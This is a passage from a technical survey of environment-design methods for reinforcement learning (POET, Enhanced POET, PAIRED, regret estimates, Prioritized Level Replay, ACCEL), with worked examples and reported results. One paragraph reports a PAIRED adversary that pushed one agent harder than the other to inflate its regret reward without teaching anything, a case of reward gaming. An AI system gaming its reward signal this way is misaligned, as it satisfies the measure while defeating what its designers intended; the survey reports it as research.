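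When a space is too wide, most levels are trivial or impossible. Rutherford and colleagues measure this with a learnability score, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. The score is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time and zero for one it always or never solves. Randomly drawn levels averaged 0.01 over the course of training, far below the 0.09 of a level solved nine times in ten, so the agent must have solved nearly all of them either almost always or almost never. The levels their method selected averaged 0.22.

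Kinetix shows how much trivial and impossible levels can harm training. On its largest scenes, agents trained by domain randomisation did worse on the test levels than a random policy. The generator discards scenes that are solved when the agent does nothing, but no practical test can identify all the impossible ones. Choosing levels by learnability removes both kinds. When Matthews and colleagues switched off the do-nothing filter on medium-sized scenes and kept the learnability score, performance hardly changed.

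Selecting environments matters less when the generator already produces good ones. Craftax reliably generates solvable worlds, and only one of the curriculum methods that Matthews and colleagues tried on it clearly beat domain randomisation. They tested on ordinary random worlds, which also favours domain randomisation.

Selection also can't find levels that the generator almost never draws. In batches of 25,000 coin-toss mazes on the five-by-five grid, a 16-move maze would appear about once every 168 batches, and on larger grids the equivalent maze would in practice never appear. A teacher that needs such levels has to build them, for example by altering simpler levels a little at a time.

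## Evolving environments alongside agents: POET

A teacher that builds hard levels by altering simpler ones needs rules for which levels to alter and which results to keep. Brant and Stanley's system kept a maze only if some current navigator could solve it, so its mazes could become harder only through random drift. POET, by Wang and colleagues, adds training. It lets a walker practise on a course that it can't finish yet, so it can accept courses slightly beyond what any walker can currently do.

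### How the loop works

POET keeps a list of pairs, each with one course and one walker that trains on it. The list starts with a single pair, a flat course and a walker with random weights, and grows to at most 20. POET trains every walker in every iteration (step 6). At set intervals it also creates new courses (steps 1 to 5) and tries walkers on each other's courses (step 7).

1. Find the courses that may reproduce. A course qualifies if its walker scores at least 200, which usually means the walker reaches the far end.
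2. Make up to 512 altered copies of these courses. The program raises or lowers some of the terrain settings by a fixed step, such as 0.2 for stump height or 0.4 for gap width, and picks a new random seed. Each new course starts with a copy of its parent's walker.
3. Apply the minimal criterion, which drops any new course where the copied walker scores below 50 or above 300.
4. Rank the remaining courses by novelty. The score works as in novelty search, but it compares terrain settings instead of behaviour, uses the five nearest neighbours and draws them from the current courses and an archive of retired ones.
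5. Go down the ranking and try every current walker on each new course. The best one becomes that course's walker. If its score still falls between 50 and 300, the course joins the list, until the quota for that round is full. When the list has more than 20 pairs, the oldest ones leave it and their courses go into the archive.
6. Train each walker on its own course with one step of evolution strategies.
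7. Test transfers. For each course, the program tries all the other walkers, both as they are and after one training step on that course. If the best of them beats the current walker, a copy takes its place.

The paper gives two descriptions of how POET selects new courses. According to the supplement, POET ranks them by novelty, as above, but according to the main text, it adds the lowest-scoring courses first when too many pass.

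Evolution strategies, the training method in step 6, estimates which way to change a walker's weights by trying random changes. The program makes 512 copies of the walker, adds different random noise to each copy's weights, and runs them all on the course. If θ stands for the weights, εᵢ for the noise in copy i, σ for the size of the noise and E for the score, the estimated slope is

g = (1/nσ) [E(θ + σε₁)ε₁ + … + E(θ + σεₙ)εₙ].

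Suppose there is one weight, two copies and σ = 0.1. The copy with ε = 1 scores 200 and the copy with ε = −1 scores 150. The slope is (200 − 150)/0.2 = 250, so the weight should go up. In practice, the program replaces the scores with ranks before adding them up, which makes the estimate less noisy. Wang and colleagues note that any reinforcement learning method could replace this one.

### Testing whether POET's route matters

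POET's walkers learned to jump wide gaps and climb down oversized stairs. Wang and colleagues ran three comparisons to find out whether the walkers needed POET to learn these skills.

The first experiment used evolution strategies alone to train new walkers directly on five courses that POET had created and solved. Each course got five runs of up to 16,000 training steps. On the course with wide gaps, the walkers stopped at the edge. The new walkers solved none of the five courses, and their best score on any of them was 39.6.

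The second comparison used a hand-built curriculum. A walker started on flat ground, and each time it scored 200, the course moved closer to the target, with each terrain setting staying the same or rising by one step. The walker could train for as many steps as POET had spent along the target's line of ancestors, including transfers. Wang and colleagues graded the targets by how many of three thresholds they met: stumps at least 2.4 high, gaps at least 6 wide and roughness of at least 4.5. The standard hard version of the walker test goes up to only 2, 3 and 1 on these settings. The curriculum often solved targets that met one threshold but fell well short on those that met two or three.

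The third comparison used three new POET runs without transfers. None of them solved a course that met all three thresholds, whereas the runs with transfers did.

Wang and colleagues report one transfer that shows how this can help. On flat ground, a walker had learned to shuffle forward on its knees. At iteration 400, POET copied this course and added small stumps, where the kneeling walker kept stumbling and scored 207. Over several hundred iterations, it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred this upright walker back to the flat course, where it developed a faster gait and reached 349. The kneeling walker reached only 309 when trained on flat ground for 3,000 iterations without transfers. A teacher that only moves to harder courses would not have produced this improvement.

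These comparisons favour POET because the targets were all courses it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target someone picks in advance. The curriculum was also a simple one, which never sent a walker back to an easier course or tried a different route. The experiments show that POET can solve courses that this curriculum can't, but a better curriculum might solve them too. The test without transfers is more informative, since it changes only one part of the system.

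*Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (Dharna, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) also studied transfers, adapting POET to a video game where the player has to carry a key to a door while monsters give chase. Many random levels of this game are impossible, so the researchers changed the minimal criterion to accept only levels that a planning program could win and a player making random moves could not. After each run they sorted the levels into types by features such as the number of monsters and the length of the route. Most transfers happened between levels of the same type, but 39 to 75 per cent of the solved levels had involved a transfer from another type. The researchers didn't rerun these levels without them, so we can't tell whether the transfers were needed. When they removed the minimal criterion, most levels became alike and the system solved a smaller share of them.

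### Enhanced POET

The original POET could only vary a few kinds of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of terrain settings with a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network of the kind that generates Picbreeder's images. For each position along the course, the network returns the height of the ground. It starts with no hidden neurons, so the first courses are flat or gently sloped. Mutations then add neurons and connections, and the ground becomes more irregular. In principle, a large enough network can produce any landscape.

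This made novelty harder to measure, because the program no longer had a short list of terrain settings to compare. Wang and colleagues instead compared courses by how the walkers ranked on them, a measure they call PATA-EC ("Performance of All Transferred Agents Environment Characterization"). A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and comes last there, but it may come first on a course full of stumps, where the raised leg helps.

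The table works through an example with made-up scores for five walkers. The program first runs every walker on both courses. It then clips the scores, here to between 50 and 300, because differences among walkers that all fail badly or all succeed easily give little information about what a course can teach. Finally, it ranks the walkers on each course and spaces the ranks evenly from −0.5 (worst) to 0.5 (best).

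| Walker | Flat: score | Flat: clipped | Flat: rank value | Stumps: score | Stumps: clipped | Stumps: rank value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 320 | 300 | 0.5 | −60 | 50 | −0.5 | 1 |
| B | 280 | 280 | 0.25 | 90 | 90 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 240 | 240 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| D | 190 | 190 | −0.25 | 120 | 120 | 0 | −0.25 |
| E | 110 | 110 | −0.5 | 260 | 260 | 0.5 | −1 |

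The distance between the two courses is the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

√(1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 + 1) = √2.375 ≈ 1.54.

With five walkers, the largest possible distance is √2.5, or about 1.58, which occurs when one course reverses the other's ranking of the walkers. The stump course is therefore very different from the flat one. If a third course is a gentle slope on which every walker scores 40 points less than on flat ground, the ranking doesn't change, so its distance from the flat course is zero even though it is harder. PATA-EC rewards courses that require different skills, and the minimal criterion controls difficulty.

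PATA-EC doesn't use any information about what a course looks like, so it could work for mazes or games as well as terrain. But on the original kind of terrain, POET needed about 82 per cent more training steps with PATA-EC than with the hand-made measure to produce the same variety of courses.

A stricter transfer rule let POET solve equally hard and varied courses with about 80 per cent of the computing. In the original version, a walker could replace another by beating it once, possibly by luck, and the program ran a training step for every candidate. Under the new rule, a candidate must beat the best of the current walker's last five scores before it gets a training step, and again afterwards. The share of transfer tests that led to a replacement fell from about 50 to 22 per cent.

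Wang and colleagues then repeated their comparison with direct training on the new terrain. They picked 15 courses, one each from the early, middle and late parts of five runs, choosing the course with the lowest starting score each time. They tried to solve each course with evolution strategies and with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. They also tried both methods with a curriculum that started from flat ground and raised the hills towards their full height in steps of 2 per cent. These methods solved early courses but not the late ones. Since PPO failed too, the earlier failures weren't just a weakness of evolution strategies.

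### Specialists

POET produces specialized walkers rather than one that can cross any course. When Wang and colleagues tested the walkers from one Enhanced POET run on the run's first 80 courses, each walker solved its own course but did poorly on most later ones and had limited success even on many earlier ones. Training does not reward walkers for generalizing, since each walker's score depends only on the course it is currently paired with.

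Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, trained a single walker to handle many courses instead. Like POET, their method, ACCEL, edits earlier levels. On the settings of six of POET's hardest courses, its average success rates ranged from zero to 12 per cent. This test was harder for ACCEL than for POET, because POET's walkers practised on one fixed arrangement of obstacles, while ACCEL's walker met a new arrangement in every trial. On a wider range of courses that met all three of POET's difficulty thresholds, ACCEL's walker succeeded 12 per cent of the time.

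ACCEL also generated courses that met all three thresholds, without transfers or a population of walkers. Wang and colleagues had found that POET couldn't solve any such course without transfers, so transfers seem to be only one way to reach hard terrain. The better approach depends on the robot's job, since a robot that always works on one difficult site could use a specialist, while one that meets unfamiliar ground needs a general skill. With specialists, someone also has to choose which walker to send.

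Some evidence suggests that POET's later walkers are less narrow. Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning*, reran Enhanced POET and also built a version in which each walker's neural network could grow. Walkers from late in a run coped better than early ones with courses they had not trained on. The best version of their system solved 90 per cent of 60 courses from the other methods, though this result pools 20 different walkers.

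### Computing costs

The original POET runs took about ten days on 256 processor cores, or roughly 61,000 core-hours. Enhanced POET ran for twelve days on 750 cores, or 216,000 core-hours. Parker-Holder and colleagues used one GPU and estimated that their walker took 2.07 billion simulated steps. They put this at less than 0.05 per cent of POET's total in their introduction, but at less than 0.5 per cent in their results section. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) also gives less than 0.5 per cent.

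A rough count supports the larger figure. In the original experiment, 20 walkers trained for 25,200 iterations, with 512 attempts per iteration and at most 2,000 steps per attempt. That makes at most 516 billion steps, and 2.07 billion is 0.4 per cent of that total. Transfer tests add to POET's total, but they would have to make it eight times as large to bring the share down to 0.05 per cent. Even at 0.4 per cent the difference is large, although POET's total covers a whole population of walkers.

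The computation required also limits how thoroughly researchers can check their results. Each run took Nasir and colleagues between 50,000 and 200,000 CPU hours, so they ran each method only twice.

### When the new courses run out

The original POET's running count of new courses created and eventually solved stopped growing after about 20,000 iterations, because its few terrain settings could not describe any more challenges that were both new and possible. With CPPN terrain, the count kept rising for all 60,000 iterations, though a little more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which need more training before they can generate new ones. The researchers expect the count to level off eventually, because there is a limit to what a two-legged walker can physically cross.

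They think the algorithm has no limit and only the world around it does. The experiment by Nasir and colleagues suggests that the walker's neural network may be a limit too. In their runs of Enhanced POET, which used 20 pairs instead of 40, the count began to rise more slowly after about 13,000 iterations when the walkers had the usual two layers of 40 neurons. When the networks could grow, it kept rising at a steady rate. Two runs per method are too few to settle the question, and the version with growing networks also ran many more trials. But if a fixed network runs out of capacity, an endless supply of terrain would not be enough to sustain learning.

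### What later work has kept

Later systems have mostly kept POET's method of producing tasks, which starts with simple tasks, alters those the agent has mastered, and discards results that are too easy or too hard. ACCEL, for example, keeps the editing but replaces POET's fixed score limits of 50 and 300, which suit only the walker, with an estimate of regret that works in other environments. Later systems have less often kept POET's large population of agents.

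Some researchers have extended the idea of evolving a problem and its solution together. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025) describes versions that change the robot's body as well as its controller and terrain. It also describes LLM-POET, which uses a language model instead of random mutation to propose new terrain for soft robots. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) lists a more recent descendant, COvolve, in which a language model writes the code for both the levels and the agents' controllers.

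## Generating hard but solvable environments by regret: PAIRED

POET's fixed score limits suit only its walker. Dennis and colleagues wanted a way to judge difficulty that would work in any environment. Their method, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), trains two agents on the same levels and looks for levels where one succeeds and the other fails. Such a level is solvable, since one agent solved it, and the weaker agent probably still has something to learn from it.

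### The teacher's problem

An agent that sees only part of its world, such as the few squares in front of it, acts in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Dennis and colleagues call the version with free parameters an underspecified POMDP, or UPOMDP:

M = ⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩.

A, O and S are the actions, observations and states. T gives the probability of each next state, I determines what the agent observes, R is the reward and γ is the discount factor. T also depends on the setting chosen from Θ. A level θ can use a different setting at each time step. For a robot, a level could be a series of pushes.

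Let U(π, θ) be the expected return of policy π on level θ. The teacher's rule Λ maps a policy to a distribution over levels, but the definition doesn't specify which distribution. Dennis and colleagues point out that decision theorists have long faced the same problem of how to choose when nobody knows how likely each situation is. Drawing levels uniformly matches Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all cases as equally likely. Picking the level with the lowest U(π, θ) matches Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which prefers the policy with the best worst case. PAIRED matches Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule.

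Dennis and colleagues also prove that almost any way of ranking policies corresponds to some teacher, so choosing a teacher involves choosing which policies count as good. The main condition is that the ranking never places one policy above another if the first policy's best result is worse than the second's worst.

### Random levels and impossible levels

The lack of structure in random levels becomes a bigger problem when the instructions vary too. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, report that randomly paired instructions and levels are often impossible to solve. Their method, ATLAS, designs the instructions and levels together, and its advantage over random sampling was largest where solvable pairs were rare.

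A teacher that minimises the agent's return is rewarded for making levels unsolvable. In a maze, the surest way to lower the return is to wall in the goal, which gives the lowest possible score. The agent then gets the same reward whatever it does, so it learns nothing.

Dennis and colleagues showed this with a simulated one-legged hopping robot. An adversary trained to choose the environment's parameters applied extra torques to the robot's joints. Over the first 300 rounds of training, the researchers raised the adversary's maximum strength from 10 to 100 per cent of the robot's own. At full strength, the version trained to minimise the robot's return drove its reward to zero and kept it there. A designer could cap the torque, but would need to know the right cap.

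### Regret

The regret of a policy on a level is the return it misses out on:

Regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ),

where π* is the best policy for that level. An impossible level has zero regret, because even the best policy fails. A level the agent has mastered has zero regret too. A teacher that maximises regret therefore avoids both kinds. Minimax regret is the aim of finding the policy whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible.

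The table compares two policies on three levels, the last of which is impossible.

| | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of levels | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Best possible return | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Return of policy 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Return of policy 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Regret of policy 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Regret of policy 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

Policy 1 has the higher average return, 0.828 against 0.684. The policies tie on worst-case return, because both get 0 on level C. The largest regret is 0.5 for policy 1 and 0.2 for policy 2, so policy 2 is better under minimax regret.

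A teacher that minimises return would train both policies on level C, where neither can improve. A teacher that maximises regret would train policy 1 on level B and policy 2 on level A.

Minimax regret ignores how common each level is. Policy 2 has the higher average only if level B is more than half as common as level A, and here it is a tenth as common. If the agent will meet levels in these proportions, policy 1 is the better choice. Minimax regret makes more sense when nobody knows the proportions, or when a rare failure matters a lot. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for example, tests it as a way to keep agents from learning the wrong goal.

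Dennis and colleagues prove a more specific advantage of minimax regret. When every result is either a success or a failure, it picks a policy that succeeds on every solvable level, provided that such a policy exists and that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the spread of rewards within either group. Failing on a solvable level gives a regret at least as large as this gap, while a policy that succeeds on every solvable level always has a smaller regret.

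Maximizing average return gives no such guarantee. In one example, a policy scores 75 on all five levels, which counts as success. Each of five rival policies scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth. The rivals have a higher average, 80, but each fails one level.

### How PAIRED works

Nobody knows the best possible return on a new maze, so PAIRED estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist. The agent the researchers want to train is the protagonist, and the adversary builds the levels. In the maze experiments, each round of training goes as follows.

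1. The adversary builds a maze on a 13 by 13 grid. It places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 walls, one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times, seeing only a five-by-five patch of it.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The adversary and the antagonist get the regret as their reward, and the protagonist gets its negative.

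Neither agent can affect the other's return, so the last step adds noise to each agent's reward. Dennis and colleagues found that the two agents developed more complex behaviour when trained on the ordinary maze reward than on regret, although they used regret for the agents they tested on new mazes.

If both agents fail, the estimated regret is zero, so the adversary gains nothing from an impossible maze. Among mazes that the protagonist fails, the adversary gains more from easier ones, because an agent that reaches the goal receives 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed). With 250 steps allowed, the antagonist receives 0.93 for a maze it solves in 20 steps and 0.64 for one it solves in 100. Once the protagonist can solve short mazes, the adversary gains only from harder ones, so the difficulty rises.

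However, this reward rule doesn't meet the condition for the guarantee about success and failure. The reward is between 0.1 and nearly 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so rewards for success vary by almost 0.9, far more than the 0.1 gap between a failure and the lowest-scoring success. A smaller bonus for speed, with rewards for success between 0.6 and 1, would meet the condition and still favour easier mazes.

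### The equilibrium theorem

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist's policy is a minimax regret policy if PAIRED's three networks reach a Nash equilibrium and the adversary and antagonist together are also playing their best joint response to the protagonist.

The proof treats the adversary and the antagonist as one player. This player gains exactly what the protagonist loses, so the game is two-player and zero-sum, and the minimax theorem applies. At equilibrium, the protagonist's strategy therefore minimizes the opponent's best possible payoff. The opponent gets that payoff by choosing the level where the protagonist falls furthest short of the best policy and playing that policy, so the payoff equals the protagonist's maximum regret.

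The assumption about joint responses matters because the adversary and the antagonist can block each other's progress. The adversary gets no reward for a harder maze that the antagonist can't solve, and the antagonist has no incentive to learn to solve mazes that the adversary never generates. Without this assumption, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, since it could always copy the antagonist. This guarantee is weak if the antagonist performs poorly.

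Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, explain why the theorem doesn't cover PAIRED as used in practice. The proof assumes a finite set of deterministic policies. When both sides use neural networks, training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and the minimax theorem no longer holds.

In their alternative, the teacher chooses from a fixed set of levels instead of building them with a network. It adjusts the probability of choosing each level and gets a bonus for spreading the probabilities out. This makes the teacher's side of the problem simple enough to prove that training converges, though only to a policy that small changes can't improve. The method beat earlier ones in two of three environments, but for these tests the researchers dropped some of the proof's assumptions because keeping them hurt performance.

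### Mazes and the hopping robot

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomisation, a return-minimising adversary, and a variant of the latter that draws agents and adversaries from populations, which was their nearest equivalent to POET. The mazes that agents could solve kept getting longer only with PAIRED.

They then tested agents on mazes they had not trained on, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. All the methods did well on simple layouts. On a hand-designed labyrinth, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts, against 10 per cent with the return-minimising adversary and none with domain randomisation. On a harder maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in nine of 50 attempts (18 per cent) and the others never did. In the hopper test, PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable, and the resulting policy coped better with changes in mass and friction.

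PAIRED did worse in a later rerun. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, ran it with two rules for the number of walls. Its agents solved the harder maze in 0 or 1 per cent of attempts, depending on the rule, and the labyrinth in 27 or 46 per cent.

The published NeurIPS 2020 reviews of the paper by Dennis and colleagues raised doubts that later work supported. One reviewer objected that the antagonist must give systematically wrong estimates of regret, since there is little reason to expect it to play better than the protagonist. Another asked how often the adversary and antagonist coordinate, and a third asked where the method would fail. Two reviewers raised their scores after the researchers responded, one because new experiments on the first objection were under way.

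The appendix of the published paper compares other ways to estimate regret. One uses the best agent in a population as the antagonist, and another, called Flexible PAIRED, uses whichever of two agents is currently doing better. Both did worse than the original PAIRED in the mazes. Dennis and colleagues suggest that the adversary can't coordinate with the antagonist because the antagonist keeps changing.

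### The adversary is hard to train

PAIRED's adversary makes dozens of choices before it gets a reward, with no indication of which walls mattered. The two agents also keep changing, so the same maze gives a different reward later. Small changes to the adversary's design can greatly affect the results. Dennis and colleagues tried an adversary that went through the 169 squares in order and chose what to put in each. Agents trained with it solved mazes with an average path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the usual design. The researchers suspect that this adversary mostly builds impossible mazes before it is trained, so both agents fail and the regret is zero.

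Mediratta and colleagues identified another problem, entropy collapse, in which the adversary settles on a narrow range of levels too early. In one of their maze experiments, the adversary built mazes with fewer and fewer walls during training. They addressed this by giving all three networks an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping choices varied.

They also found a case where the protagonist never caught up with the antagonist. In a car-racing game, the adversary discovered early on some tracks that the protagonist handled badly and the antagonist handled well. It kept building simple tracks like these because they kept producing regret. The estimated regret was real, but it didn't lead to learning, and after five million steps the protagonist still couldn't drive a simple round track. Mediratta and colleagues had the protagonist imitate the antagonist's choices as well as learn from reward,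 and in some runs the antagonist also imitated the protagonist.

The table shows their results on new levels. The last row gives the strongest of the methods that replay or edit stored levels.

| Method | Mazes with 25 walls (% solved) | Mazes with 0 to 60 walls (% solved) | Car racing (mean score on 20 tracks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24 | 21 | 26 |
| With entropy bonus | 45 | 52 | 498 |
| With one-way imitation | 18 | 49 | 129 |
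| With mutual imitation | 18 | 11 | 220 |
| With bonus and one-way imitation | 59 | 47 | 386 |
| With bonus and mutual imitation | 39 | 45 | 641 |
| Replay or editing | 64 | 61 | 531 |

The entropy bonus helped everywhere. Imitation was needed for the best result in car racing, but it made the agents worse in some of the mazes. A different combination was best in each column, so anyone using these fixes has to tune them for each environment, which is the kind of work PAIRED was meant to remove.

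Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, address the delayed reward. Their teacher builds each part of the maze only when the agent first sees it, and gets a reward for that part immediately. They tested it on mazes where the agent may need to find a key because a locked door blocks the route. In most random mazes of this kind, the agent can ignore the key, so useful levels are rare.

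The method beat all the others on these mazes, and its lead grew as the training mazes grew from 13 by 13 squares to 21 by 21. Training took about four times as long as with replay methods. The method also requires a program that can work out which part of the level the agent is looking at, which is easy in a grid but harder in a three-dimensional world.

### When the estimate of regret fails

Dennis and colleagues worried that the antagonist might stop improving, which would limit how hard the levels could get. They saw little sign of this in their mazes, but it matters more where success is rare. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) reports that PAIRED failed to learn at all when the adversary built web pages for agents to use. Flexible PAIRED did much better because it always subtracts the weaker agent's return from the stronger one's, which gives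 the adversary a steadily positive signal. It gives up the coordination that the theorem assumes, but this seems worthwhile when a fixed antagonist is too weak to provide any signal.

Choosing the best agent doesn't help if none succeeds. *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that in one set of grid tasks, often no agent in the population earned any reward, so the regret was zero and the adversary had nothing to learn from. Adding a reward for difficulty solved this, but it requires a way to measure difficulty, such as counting the elements on a web page, and a page with more elements isn't always harder.

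The opposite error is a large regret that doesn't reflect anything about the level. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, describes a robot experiment in which the PAIRED adversary could change the forces it applied during an episode. It pushed the protagonist noticeably harder than the antagonist, which widened the gap between their scores without teaching the protagonist anything. The researchers never fully established how it told the two agents apart, but it may have been because they had begun to visit different situations. In the published hopper experiment, the adversary sees only the time step and both agents get the same torques, so it can't treat them differently.

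### Regret that training can't remove

Learning can stall even with a perfect measure of regret if the agent can't see enough of its environment. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, one with the goal on the left and the other with the goal on the right. The agent gets a reward of 1 for turning toward the goal and −1 for turning away from it.

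An agent that always goes left has a regret of 0 in one maze and 2 in the other. The best an agent can do is turn at random, which gives an average return of 0 and a regret of 1 in both mazes. Training cannot reduce this regret, so Beukman and colleagues call it irreducible.

Suppose the environment also contains ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 0.9. Regret in these mazes is at most 0.9, so a teacher that maximises regret keeps choosing the two T-mazes equally often. The agent already satisfies minimax regret, but it may never learn to solve an ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. PAIRED's regret estimate can cause the same problem, because it uses the return from the antagonist's best attempt, which one lucky turn in a T-maze can raise to 1.

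Their solution, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, applies the rule in stages. The teacher and agent first play the usual game, in which the teacher chooses a set of levels. The method then fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on those levels, and the two play again on the remaining levels. The agent can change its behaviour only in situations it can tell apart from the earlier ones. This continues until the teacher has used every level. Beukman and colleagues prove that the largest regret never rises, and that each stage lowers the worst regret on the remaining levels or leaves it unchanged.

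They tested an approximate version, called ReMiDi, against a replay method that used exact regret. In one game, the agent has to pull the correct one of 64 levers. It can see the answer on some levels but not on others, and the rewards and penalties are ten times larger on the hidden levels. Guessing on a hidden level has a regret of about 19.7, while the regret on a visible level is at most 2, so the replay method trained almost entirely on hidden levels. Both agents guessed correctly on those about once in 64 attempts, the best possible rate. On the visible levels, ReMiDi's agent was always right and the replay method's agent failed.

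The same thing happened with simulated robots. The teacher could choose between ordinary walking and a level that required an action the robot had no way to know. ReMiDi's two-legged walker reached an average return of 344 on ordinary walking, compared with 126 for the replay method. For a four-legged robot, the returns were 257 and −50.

ReMiDi requires checking whether the agent's observations so far could have come from an earlier level. Beukman and colleagues could do this exactly in their test environments, but it would often be impractical elsewhere. They designed those environments to contain irreducible regret, which they acknowledge hasn't been a major problem in many of the usual benchmarks. One reason they give is that current regret estimates are inaccurate, so teachers don't settle on the levels with the highest true regret. Better estimates could therefore make the problem worse.

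## Replaying, editing and scoring environments

A random generator can replace the trained adversary. Each level is scored after the agent has played it, and the agent trains mainly on the highest-scoring levels. This takes less compute and avoids the difficulties of training PAIRED's adversary. The quality of the curriculum then depends mostly on how the levels are scored.

### Prioritized Level Replay

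Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, took their score from a by-product of training. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network, the value function, which predicts how much reward the agent will still collect. If V(oₜ) is its prediction from the observation at step t, and rₜ is the reward at that step, the prediction error is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ).

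A positive error means the step went better than predicted. For each step, Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) adds up the errors from that step to the end of the episode, giving later errors less weight, and takes the absolute value of the sum. The level's score is the average of these values over all steps.

The method relies on a guess that the value function's errors are large on levels at the limit of the agent's ability, where the return keeps changing. If the agent always fails a level, its return is always zero, which the value function soon learns to predict. Favouring levels with large errors should therefore produce a curriculum of rising difficulty without anyone labelling levels as easy or hard.

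At the start of each episode, PLR either draws a new level or replays a stored one. It ranks the stored levels by score and weights each by one over its rank. Because old scores were measured on an earlier version of the agent, PLR also gives weight to levels that the agent hasn't played for a long time.

Suppose three stored levels rank first, second and third, and the agent last played them 0, 10 and 30 episodes ago. Based on rank alone, their replay probabilities are 55, 27 and 18 per cent. If time since last play counts for 30 per cent of the choice, the probabilities become 38, 27 and 35 per cent, so the lowest-ranked level gets a new score fairly soon.

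The researchers trained agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and tested them on new levels. PLR significantly improved test results in 10 games compared with choosing training levels uniformly. Combined with a leading method that alters the agent's input images, it raised the average test return more than 76 per cent above the standard baseline. PLR needs only a generator that can rebuild a level from its seed.

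### Learning only from screened levels

The original PLR also trains the agent on every new level it draws, before assessing whether the level is useful for training. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) argued in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that the agent should play these levels without learning from them. In their version, robust PLR, the first attempt at a level only produces a score, and the agent's weights change only when it replays a stored level.

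Their argument treats PLR as a game with two teachers, one that maximises regret and one that picks levels at random. If the first teacher chooses a share p of the training episodes, and returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, then at equilibrium the agent's worst regret is within

2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

of the best achievable. With returns between 0 and 1 and p at one half, this margin is 1, which guarantees nothing, since regret can't exceed 1 anyway. At p = 0.95 the margin is 0.1. It vanishes when all the learning comes from the regret-maximising teacher, as in robust PLR. The proof assumes that this teacher knows the true regret and that training reaches an equilibrium.

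Jiang and colleagues found that robust PLR beat PLR and PAIRED on human-designed mazes and on car-racing tracks copied from Formula 1. They also replaced robust PLR's random generator with PAIRED's adversary, and this combination beat PAIRED alone.

Robust PLR runs some simulations only to screen levels, without training the agent on them. On Rutherford and colleagues' robot-navigation task, it took 84 minutes, while the original PLR took 42. Their own method allows any mixture of screened and random levels. Training only on screened levels worked best on the robot task, but an even mixture did slightly better in mazes. The experiments therefore support ignoring unscreened levels less strongly than the theory does.

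### Editing the best levels

Replay can only keep levels that the generator happens to draw. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* introduces ACCEL, which adds an editing step to robust PLR. After the agent trains on a stored level, ACCEL makes small random changes to a copy, such as adding or moving walls, and has the agent play the copy without learning from it. If the copy scores high enough, it joins the store. Repeated edits can build up structures that the generator would almost never draw at random.

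Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested how much editing alone can achieve in ATLAS, which edits both instructions and levels. One version started only from single rooms with one object and a one-step instruction, so all further complexity had to come from edits. It ended up performing about as well as a version that also drew complex levels at random.

Edits of 7 to 10 changes worked well, and edits of 20 changes did about as well. Performance fell by about 15 per cent with three changes per edit and by about 40 per cent with one.

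### Two estimates of regret

Robust PLR and ACCEL need a regret score that doesn't require an antagonist. Jiang and colleagues replaced PLR's original score because it can favour policies whose results vary widely, and proposed two others. Positive value loss (PVL) counts only the cases in which the agent did better than predicted:

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(0, δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …).

T is the length of the episode, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later errors count. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares the prediction with Rₘₐₓ, the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level:

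MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (Rₘₐₓ − V(oₜ)).

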